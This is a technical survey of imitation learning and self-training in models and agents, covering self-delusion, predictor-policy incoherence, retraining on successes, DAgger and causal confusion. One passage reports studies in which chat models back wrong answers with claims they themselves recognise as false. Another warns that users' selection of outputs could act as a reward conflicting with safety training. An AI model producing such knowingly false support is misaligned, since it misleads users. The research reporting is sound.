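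An older method, DAgger, also asks an expert to label situations that the learner itself has reached. It aims to reduce errors from unfamiliar situations. Its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets closer to predicting the expert's actions exactly, whereas self-delusion remains even in a perfect predictor with unlimited data.

Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. Suppose a record shows that the expert opened box 1 and found a prize, but the model samples box 2. The record does not show what box 2 contained at the time. An engineer might continue with another record in which the expert opened box 2, but in that record the prize was in box 2. Because the expert always opens the box with the prize, no record shows anyone finding a frog. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about what the hidden facts might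 be, and in 2021 they described the general problem as open.

### The padlock experiment

Without an expert, a model can still learn from its own attempts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), using a padlock with 15 switches that opens when the switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten settings of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change at random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they need at most 15 moves. A model trained on their games can learn the first ten settings but cannot know the last five.

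Experts flip one of the last five switches only when it is in the wrong position, and never have to flip it again. A model that has just flipped some of these switches at random therefore predicts that the lock will open, as it would after the same moves by an expert. Douglas and colleagues measured this false certainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the lock opening and the correct ones. After training on expert games, the divergence was 1.386, the same as for complete certainty about an event with a true probability of one in four. They then had the model play, labeled its games as successes or failures, and continued training on them, after which the divergence fell to 0.177.

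| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play, without expert games | Not reported | 0.05% |

The model trained on random play received as many training steps as the other model did in its two phases combined, yet it almost never opened the lock. Nearly all the skill came from the demonstrations. The model's own attempts removed most of the false certainty but barely changed the success rate, because recognizing that the code is unknown doesn't reveal it. Flipping each of the last five switches once passes through only 6 of their 32 combinations, so it would open the lock 18.75 percent of the time. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that practice corrects a model's predictions than that it improves play. It also used a small network and an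 artificial game.

### Why practice removes the error

When a model makes its own attempts, its action is independent of the hidden fact. If it opens boxes at random, half of its records for each box show a frog. A model that learns from these records with an ordinary prediction loss gets P(prize | a) = 1/2, the same value the intervention formula gives, without any causal reasoning. Douglas and colleagues prove this for a single decision and extend the argument to longer histories. The environment must draw the hidden fact independently of the model's action and show the real outcome, but it doesn't have to reveal the hidden fact during training.

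Reward training on a model's own actions supplies such outcomes. At the fork with the radio, a policy-gradient model starts to take Hill Road on both kinds of morning. These trips average 36 minutes, so training shifts the model toward River Road. If the model plays many sets of slot machines, repeating a bad choice lowers its return, so training makes it less likely to do so.

A reward objective isn't enough by itself to correct the error. A value-based offline method trained on the survey estimates an average of 15 minutes for Hill Road and 20 for River Road, so it chooses Hill Road every morning. Its trips then average 36 minutes, which is worse than the clone's. In the padlock experiment, the second phase used a prediction loss and still removed most of the error. As with the forgetting of old skills, the difference comes mainly from who produced the data.

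The outcomes must also come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues consider a language model whose text goes onto the web and then into the next training set. Retraining on this text reinforces the model's errors, because the text contains no response from the world that could correct them.

### Hidden information in text

A language model learns from writers who knew things that their text doesn't contain, such as what they had read or what they intended. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author had usually looked it up, so the model continues the text as if its writer knew that the author was Maxwell, and presents the guess as fact.

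The error is small when the visible text already settles the question. Suppose a label on one of the boxes marks the prize correctly with probability c. The model imitates experts who know the location, so it opens the labeled box with probability c. Whichever box it opens, it then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there. Averaged over its choices, this overstates the true chance by 2c(1 − c), which is 50 percentage points for a useless label (c = 0.5) and about 2 for a label that is right 99 percent of the time. Ortega and colleagues accept that many practical domains may resemble the second case. The error should therefore be smaller for questions about a document in the prompt than for questions the model has to answer from memory.

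### Standing by earlier mistakes

Language models tend to build on their own errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often got wrong, and found that the models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its own as false and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent, so the models didn't make most of them out of ignorance. People who write an answer and then explain it have usually worked it out beforehand, so a model that has stated an answer is likely to continue with an explanation that supports it, as we would expect from self-delusion.

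Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors in a model's history affect its later accuracy. The model had to keep a running total. The prompt listed words with a number for each, and every turn named a word whose number the model had to add. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured whether it added correctly at turn 100, starting from whatever total it had reached. More errors in the history led to lower accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them worse.

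The prompt contained everything needed for the addition, so the models were not misled about a hidden fact of the task. But a history of errors suggests that its writer is careless, and a model that predicts text well will continue with more errors. The self-delusion here would be about the writer, not the world. Sinha and colleagues similarly explain that models predict the most likely continuation of the context.

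Versions of the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have made them aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. The history may also have influenced them less, because it left out their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to past answers. Removing the history helped the non-reasoning models too. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

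*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models on the same error placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Averaged over 14 models without reasoning training, the rate of correct answers was 64.5 percent lower when the error was in the model's reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3 percent of this gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct themselves.

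Tsui traces the gap to the fine-tuning examples, which almost never show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Further fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning examples, many with corrections, reduced the gap by 76 percent. In models fine-tuned on 600,000 answers from a reasoning model, the gap was 84.1 percent smaller. Both procedures train a model to predict recorded text, so a model can learn to correct itself without reward training of its own. However, the larger set of examples came from a model that had been trained on reward. Tsui's account is compatible with self-delusion, because in polished answers, as in the box records without frogs, whatever follows a statement always agrees with it.

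The 64.5 percent figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of the errors they had made on their own when the same text came from the user. They may not have known the answer in the remaining cases.

Reward training doesn't always stop a model from favoring its own earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model Gemma 3 which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then offered advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 13.1 percent when it was visible. The visible answer contained no new information about the city, since Gemma had just produced it from the same knowledge. When the prompt gave no advice,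 Gemma never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also favored their first answers.

Self-delusion would explain this stubbornness, but a learned preference for consistency would explain it equally well. It would not explain the study's other main finding, that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked errors through long answers by checking individual claims on the web. An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still more accurate overall. After a supported claim, its chance of making an unsupported one was 29 percent, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the factors imply rates of about 50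 percent for the larger model and 80 percent for the smallest, so the larger model's advantage was smaller after a mistake.

Chakrabarti limited the comparison to answers that mixed true and false claims, so that hard topics would not create the pattern. But hard claims may still cluster within an answer, so an intervention gives stronger evidence. As the model wrote, a program compared its word probabilities with a stronger model's and lowered the probability of words on which the two disagreed more than usual. When the program did this only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. The words after a mistake evidently affect whether another follows. But the stronger model also contributed its own knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the weaker model had taken its mistake as evidence.

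Self-delusion concerns what happens after a model makes a false statement, so it doesn't explain why the model makes the first one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyzes such statements as ordinary statistical errors, with an argument that doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

### Repetition and exploration in agents

Language-model agents face the slot-machine problem when they have to try several options and learn from the results. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a text version with ten buttons. In one test, the researchers gave the models histories of random presses in which one button appeared repeatedly. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, regardless of its reward, compared with 14 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model.

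The small model's behavior looks like that of the deluded slot-machine player, and Schmied and colleagues connect it to "copycat" errors in behavior cloning. The experiment doesn't show whether the model took its own actions as evidence of what an expert knew or had only learned to continue repetitive text, which would produce the same behavior.

The larger model had a different weakness, greediness. In 50 rounds of free play, it tried only 65 percent of the ten buttons, then stayed with the best one it had found. It was responding to rewards, which self-delusion can lead a model to ignore. Both problems may still share a source in the training data, because an expert who already knows the best option doesn't need to explore, so its demonstrations contain no exploration to imitate.

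Missing knowledge explains only part of the greediness. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to apply upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard exploration rule that adds a bonus to options the player has rarely tried. The model identified the right button in 87 percent of its written calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed the right button 21 percent of the time and the best button it had already tried 58 percent of the time.

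Reward training on the small model's own reasoning and choices weakened its preference for the button that appeared most often in its history. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, that button's share of choices fell from 70 to 35 percent. The model also tried 12 percent more of the buttons. After many repetitions, however, it still favored the frequent button, and it still explored less well than UCB. Exploration also depended on what was rewarded, since an extra reward for trying a new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50 to 70 percent.

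Prediction training also worked when the demonstrator had no private knowledge of the best button. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, which bases every choice on the visible history, and the model then performed about as well as UCB. The theory predicts that cloning is safe here because the records include everything that influenced UCB's choices. UCB's past actions therefore add no information to the history, and treating them as evidence does no harm.

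In longer tasks, an agent's history can hurt its performance even when it fits easily into the model's input. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in eight environments, including mazes and simulated shopping. With the full history, the language model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points. When a program periodically deleted all but the latest exchange, the average rose to 68.9, and the maze score rose from 39 to 83. As the history grew, the model paid more attention to its own earlier responses but about the same attention to the environment's messages.

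Wan and colleagues interpret this as few-shot imitation, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. An agent's past responses look like such examples, even when they are bad. The researchers reduced this imitation without using rewards from the environment, by training the model to prefer the action it would choose with a short history over the one it would choose with a long history. When they also deleted the history periodically, the average reached 72.5. But deleting history removes useful information, and GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history in two of the eight environments.

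Self-delusion about earlier moves cannot explain every bad action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step the prompt showed the current grid but no earlier positions or actions, so the model had no record of its moves to mislead it. Yet in three example failures, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. The researchers also estimated the model's information about its position and the value it placed on each move, and found that its actions often fell short of the best choice by those estimates. Reasoning before acting reduced the average shortfall from 0.467 to 0.268.

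## Retraining a predictor on its own successes

Self-delusion is an error about hidden facts settled before the model acted. A predictor can make a similar error about what happens after it acts, because it evaluates an action by how well the recorded agents did afterward, even though the model itself will choose the later actions. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It can occur even when the records leave nothing out, and training the model on its own successful attempts can remove it.

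### The three-card game

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A player who opens with a diamond but later plays a heart loses, and one who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose afterwards.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. Of those who open with a diamond, a quarter go on to win. Of those who open with a heart, half do. By the reweighting formula for return-conditioned models, a model asked for a win opens with a diamond with probability

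(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

Yet this model would always win after opening with a diamond. Every winning game in the records that starts with a diamond continues with two more, so the model would play those too. The one-quarter figure is correct for the random players but wrong for the model. A larger network or more of the same data would not help, because the model already predicts the records perfectly. Models with this flaw are too cautious and avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, because most of the recorded agents failed to complete them.

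Asking for a win still helps overall. The model wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players, because its later moves improve by more than its opening gets worse.

Suppose the model plays 900 games. It wins all 300 that it opens with a diamond and 300 of the 600 that it opens with a heart. The 600 wins are evenly split between the two openings, so a model retrained on them opens with a diamond half the time. When the retrained model plays, diamond openings still win twice as often as heart openings, so retraining on its wins doubles the odds of a diamond opening again.

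| Model | Odds of diamond to heart | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 37.5% |
| Predictor asked for a win | 1:2 | 66.7% |
| Retrained once on its own wins | 1:1 | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 2:1 | 83.3% |
| Retrained three times | 4:1 | 90% |

After ten rounds of retraining, the odds are 512:1. Each round uses an ordinary prediction loss.

### When repetition leads to the best policy

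Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning on success converges to an optimal policy under the following assumptions:

- The task has a fixed starting state, a finite number of steps, and finitely many states and actions.
- The reward is either 0 or 1, and it depends only on the final state and action.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability in every state.

The environment may be random. For a single decision, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to

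π₀(a) × p(a)ᵏ,

where π₀(a) is its starting probability and p(a) is its success rate. The starting probability enters once and the success rate k times, so a good action eventually dominates even if it was rare at first. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, one round of conditioning left the rare good action only as likely as the common bad one. A second round raises it to 99 percent.

For longer tasks, the proof works backward from the last decision. That decision improves first because no later decision can affect the outcome. Once the later decisions are nearly optimal, the success rate of an earlier action reflects how well it does when good decisions follow it, so the earlier decisions improve too.

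An action with a starting probability of zero never appears in the model's games, so the model cannot learn it through retraining. The theorem also assumes exact learning from unlimited data. In a finite sample, a rare action may disappear by chance.

The restriction to success or failure matters because repeated retraining optimizes the model for whatever test selects the data. At the unpredictable fork, a model retrained on its 15-minute trips keeps taking Hill Road, although River Road is faster on average.

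Reward-weighted regression handles rewards of different sizes by weighting each recorded action by its return. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that an exact version multiplies each action's probability by its expected return, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards are positive, no round of retraining makes the policy worse in any state, and the process converges to an optimal policy even in random environments. The proof does not cover the approximation errors of neural networks. At the same fork, with returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, the share of trips on River Road rises from 70 percent to 80, 87 and 92 percent over three rounds.

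### Why upside-down reinforcement learning can get worse

Upside-down reinforcement learning also collects new trajectories and retrains on them, but it lacks this guarantee. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one decision between two actions, and two goals that the user requests equally often. The first action reaches the first goal 60 percent of the time and the second goal 40 percent of the time, and the second action does the reverse.

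Suppose the model starts with the optimal policy of always choosing the action that suits the requested goal, and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The algorithm then labels every attempt with the goal it reached instead of the goal the user requested. Of the attempts that reached goal A, 60 percent used action A. The other 40 percent used action B, usually because the user had requested goal B and the action failed to reach it. The retrained model therefore chooses action A only 60 percent of the time when the user asks for goal A. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent and stays there in later rounds.

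The relabeling mixes attempts at different goals, which erases what the model had learned about each goal. Each round therefore starts from the same even mixture of actions and reweights it only once. One reweighting is enough in a deterministic environment, because an action that cannot reach the goal gets a probability of zero.

The method of Douglas and colleagues instead keeps a single goal and learns from attempts that achieved it, so each round builds on the last. In the two-goal example, keeping only the attempts that reached the goal the user requested has the same result. An optimal model then stays optimal, and a random model's odds of choosing the right action grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that this restriction turns upside-down reinforcement learning into reward-weighted regression. This filtering discards many attempts, which slows learning.

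Some practical versions come close to this restriction without being designed for it. They store past trajectories and use those with the highest returns to choose which returns to request next. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and the model learns only from stretches that run to the end of a trajectory, the store fills with attempts where a return of 1 was requested and achieved. Favoring high returns in this way can do harm when they are rare even under the best play and attempts to reach them often end badly.

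### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a small transformer that had learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of those games. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Incoherence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over moves when it is asked to win and its distribution when it is not.

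| | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to win, moving first | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Asked to win, moving second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| No request, moving first | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Incoherence, moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |

After retraining, the model played better when asked to win, including when it moved second, although it had moved first in all the fine-tuning games. It also played better as first player when it wasn't asked to win, so it did by default part of what users previously had to ask for.

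The measured incoherence fell in the first round and then rose above its starting value. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Even in the three-card game, the divergence for the opening card rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before falling. But the experiment gives stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that removing incoherence causes the improvement. Most of the gain came in the first round, and perfect play against a random opponent would score close to 1.

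### How a prediction loss can optimize reward

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, derive the equivalence, mentioned earlier, between fine-tuning on a model's own successes and a policy-gradient step. For N sampled answers, the simplest policy gradient is

(1/N) × sum of [reward × gradient of log p(answer)].

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy-gradient update. The update equals the one from ordinary prediction training on the correct answers, multiplied by the fraction of answers that were correct. If 5 answers in 100 are correct, the policy-gradient step points in the same direction as the prediction-training step but is a twentieth as long.

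The match is exact only while the answers come from the current model. After several updates on the same batch, the model is learning from answers that an earlier version wrote. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives what the prediction loss optimizes in that case. Let p₀ be the policy that produced the data and p the policy in training. The expected reward of p equals the average of (p/p₀) × reward over the data. Since u is never less than 1 + log u,

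expected reward ≥ average of [reward × (1 + log p − log p₀)].

Training a model to predict successful answers raises a lower bound on its expected reward, because the only term in the bound that training affects is reward × log p, which is the prediction objective on those answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a result by Qin and Springenberg (2025) that the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data.

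Sampling again makes the bound tight at the new policy. In the three-card game, more training on the first batch of wins cannot raise the share of diamond openings above one half, but training on a new batch raises it to two thirds. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related point that a language model trained without failed answers tends to stay near the policy that generated its data, which limits progress until the model generates new answers.

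Many rounds of sampling from a predictor, selecting its successes and retraining on them can produce the policy that a reward method would find, even though the loss function never changes. Knowing that a model was trained by prediction is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies training on action labels as supervised even when the policy collected the data itself. This classification describes the loss correctly, but readers can't infer the policy's behavior from it.

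### Selection without a designed reward

Corrêa and colleagues tested the effect of selection on a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model attempted 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, including Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacked blocks. A program checked the plans, and each new generation of the model trained on the valid ones from all earlier generations. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many problems as the original in two domains and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had at most 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

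In a comparison on Blocksworld, the number of solved problems rose from 52 to 154 with selection but only to 79 without it. The fifth generation's training set had 356 examples with selection and 4,017 without it. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the gain without selection to better formatting and instruction following. The model was trained on the same problems used to measure its progress, although only on its own solutions to them.

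The experiment imitates something that may happen without anyone planning it. People tend to publish the model answers that worked for them, and developers later train new models on text from the web. Users' choices about what to share then act as an implicit reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could conflict with safety training, and that biases in what people select could accumulate over generations of models. Their experiment selected answers with a plan-checking program rather than through users' choices, so it does not measure how strong the effect is on the real web.

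### Methods between cloning and reinforcement learning

Many training methods combine a prediction loss with some way of favoring good actions. They differ in whose actions the model learns to predict, what selects or labels those actions, and whether the improved model produces new training data.

| Method | Whose actions | What selects or labels them | New data from the improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
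| Behavior cloning | Demonstrators | Nothing | No |
| Filtered cloning on a fixed dataset | Recorded agents | Outcome | No |
| Reinforced self-training | The model | A checker or reward model | In rounds |
| Expert iteration | A search guided by the model | The search | In rounds |
| Advantage-conditioned robot training | Demonstrators, the model and human correctors | A learned value estimate | In rounds |
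| Online policy gradient | The model | Reward | Throughout training |

In reinforced self-training, a language model writes answers, a checker or reward model removes the poor ones, and the model trains on the rest. STaR, an early method of this kind, also has the model write explanations for questions it answered wrongly. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that such methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly on reasoning. Because these methods discard failures, they do not directly lower the probability of a bad answer.

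In expert iteration, a search program uses the model to explore possible moves and find a better one than the model would choose alone. The model then trains to predict that move. Programs that taught themselves Go work roughly this way. Douglas and colleagues interpret the search as a remedy for incoherence because it evaluates a move by the strong play that can follow it.

Developers also combine supervised retraining with reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) first trains a computer-use agent in repeated supervised rounds, using trajectories that passed a check. Each round restarts from the same base model with a larger dataset, which limits drift. The paper then uses online reinforcement learning to get past a plateau in the agent's abilities.

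### Robots that learn from their own attempts

A prominent example in robotics comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, which repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person taking over to correct mistakes. A label records whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second network learns to predict the remaining return from each situation. The reward is −1 per step with a large penalty for failure, so the prediction reflects both speed and the risk of failing.
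3. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the result is than expected from that situation. The robot model then learns to predict the recorded actions with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input.

The third step trains the model on all the data, including failures, with a supervised loss. The engineers label the advantage of every human correction as positive. When the robot is running, its input includes the label for positive advantage.

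On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It also did significantly better than a policy-gradient method trained on the same robot data. The gains cannot be credited to the robot's practice alone, because the human corrections added new demonstrations. Amin and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning, even though the robot model trains on a prediction loss.

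Asking a model for a positive advantage rather than a high return also reduces the problem of luck. At the unpredictable fork, the average recorded trip takes 23 minutes. River Road is 3 minutes faster than that and Hill Road averages 7 minutes slower, so a model asked for a positive advantage takes River Road. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives this robustness as one reason to replace returns with advantages in the Decision Transformer. The robustness depends on averaging over what could happen next. If the program calculates the advantage from a single trip's actual time, a lucky 15-minute trip on Hill Road still gets a positive label.

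However, averaging over the recorded agents' play can make incoherence worse. In the three-card game, the random players win 37.5 percent of the time overall but only 25 percent after opening with a diamond, so the diamond has a negative advantage even though it is the best opening. A model that always follows the positive label would open with a heart every time and could never discover the mistake from its own games. Demonstrations or human corrections could provide the missing evidence.

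Gao and colleagues remedy incoherence with better value estimates instead of practice, so they need no new data. Their estimates can be set to assume the best later actions found in the records rather than the average ones. A diamond opening is then worth 1 and a heart opening 0.5, so the diamond has the higher advantage.

Several groups have built on RECAP. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) conditions the robot's actions on a model that predicts both future situations and their value. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses RECAP as a baseline for learning across many robots, and labels only the top 30 percent of advantages as positive. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, combines advantage labels with more frequent training on high-advantage actions. This suited the goal of folding cleanly on the first try, but was less suited to teaching recovery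 because the original demonstrations contained no failures to recover from.

These methods do not always improve a policy. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) compared them on a robot that plays chess, adding the policy's own attempts to the demonstrations. Plain cloning of the demonstrations succeeded 30 percent of the time after 79,000 updates and 32 percent after 165,000. Cloning with the successful attempts added reached 33 and 34 percent, while three advantage-conditioned versions reached 30 to 31 percent and 29 to 32 percent. In the version closest to RECAP, the value network gave a positive label to 72 percent of the moments in successful attempts and 48 percent of those in failed ones. A failed attempt can contain many good actions, but labels this similar for successes and failures may have given the model little to learn from.

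## Errors outside the situations in the data

A model trained only to copy demonstrators learns only from the situations they encountered, and its first mistake may put it in a situation none of them faced. If the model is retrained on its own attempts, it learns from the situations its own actions lead to.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose engineers train a model to copy a careful driver's steering, and the model makes one decision per second. In situations the driver encountered, it picks a wrong action once in 1,000 steps, and a wrong action takes the car out of its lane. The driver never left the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too.

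Let e be the error rate and H the number of steps. The chance of making a mistake during the trip is roughly eH. The first mistake is about equally likely at every step, so on average it makes half the steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore about eH × H/2. With e = 0.001, the exact figure over 100 steps is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the trip to 200 steps raises the figure to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

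Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a clone with error rate e has a total loss over H steps at most eH² higher than the expert's. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

The damage also depends on how easy it is to recover from an error. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. On an empty road, leaving the lane might add three bad seconds, so u is 3. If a policy errs at rate e in the situations it reaches itself, its total cost over H steps is at most ueH above the expert's, which is 0.3 when e is 0.001 and H is 100. This guarantee doesn't cover a clone, because training controls its error rate only in the expert's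 situations.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a clone.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches. The expert may share control in the early rounds.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.

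Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that, with a suitable loss function and enough data per round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH yields a policy that does worse than the expert by at most ueH plus a constant. Here e is the average error of the best available policy on the collected situations. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u grows with H and the advantage disappears.

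One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training the clone on more laps by a human driver did not make it fall less often, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which adds the expert's choice of action in situations the model itself reaches, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and not at all after 15. In a Super Mario game, the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The model trained with DAgger learned to get free because its training data included the expert's actions for those situations.

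The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as part of the next input. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6 percent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 percent. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

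Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary cloning can avoid quadratic growth without an expert on call. Their main result requires four conditions:

- Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, as in most modern cloning, rather than the number of wrong predictions.
- The expert's policy is among those the model can represent.
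- The same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a transformer, so that longer tasks don't require a more complex model.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

Let n be the number of recorded trajectories, N the number of policies the model could represent, and R the highest possible total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

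8R × log(2N/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and δ at 5 percent, the limit is 0.014R. If a policy can earn up to 1 per step, R equals the number of steps, H, so the limit is 1.4 for 100 steps and 2.8 for 200. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, the limit doesn't depend on the length of the task.

The proof uses the share of trips in which the clone and the expert disagree at least once. Both pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so this share is the same whichever one is driving. On each such trip, the clone falls short of the expert by at most R. Under the four conditions, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the trips are.

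The older limit of eH² is still correct, but e is fixed in it. In the lane example, longer recordings give the same network more examples to learn from, so e falls roughly in proportion to 1/H. eH² then grows with H instead of H².

Quadratic growth can return when a condition fails. If each step has its own parameters, the model has more to learn in a longer task, and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy can grow with H², and in the worst case even asking the expert during training doesn't prevent this. The growth becomes linear again if no single action changes the expected return by much. If the model cannot represent the expert, the remaining error can still compound over the length of the task. This may partly explain why extra laps didn't help the kart, whose controller was a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel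 image.

Foster and colleagues found that the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. Each expert was a neural network and its clone had the same architecture, so the clone could represent the expert's policy. Engineers cannot be sure that a clone can represent a human demonstrator's policy.

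DAgger can also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues give a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A clone needs many demonstrations to learn the first action, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

### Causal confusion

A clone can predict the expert well and still fail because it relies on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on during almost all braking, so a network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes first, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard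 covered has to use the view of the road and drives well.

Testing on more recordings from the same driver does not reveal the error, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in several standard tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In Atari games, the previous action was shown as a small number on the screen. In Pong, adding it improved predictions on unseen demonstrations but lowered the score in play. Across the tasks, clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it, or never matched them.

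In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V, a clone that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other clone.

To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with many subsets of its inputs hidden. They then ask an expert about situations in which the network's action changes depending on which inputs are hidden, or let the network act with different subsets hidden and compare the returns. The second option uses a little reward to identify the right inputs, which the demonstrations alone don't show. Other remedies need no interaction with the environment. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets clones that repeat their previous action,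 and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to direct the network's attention.

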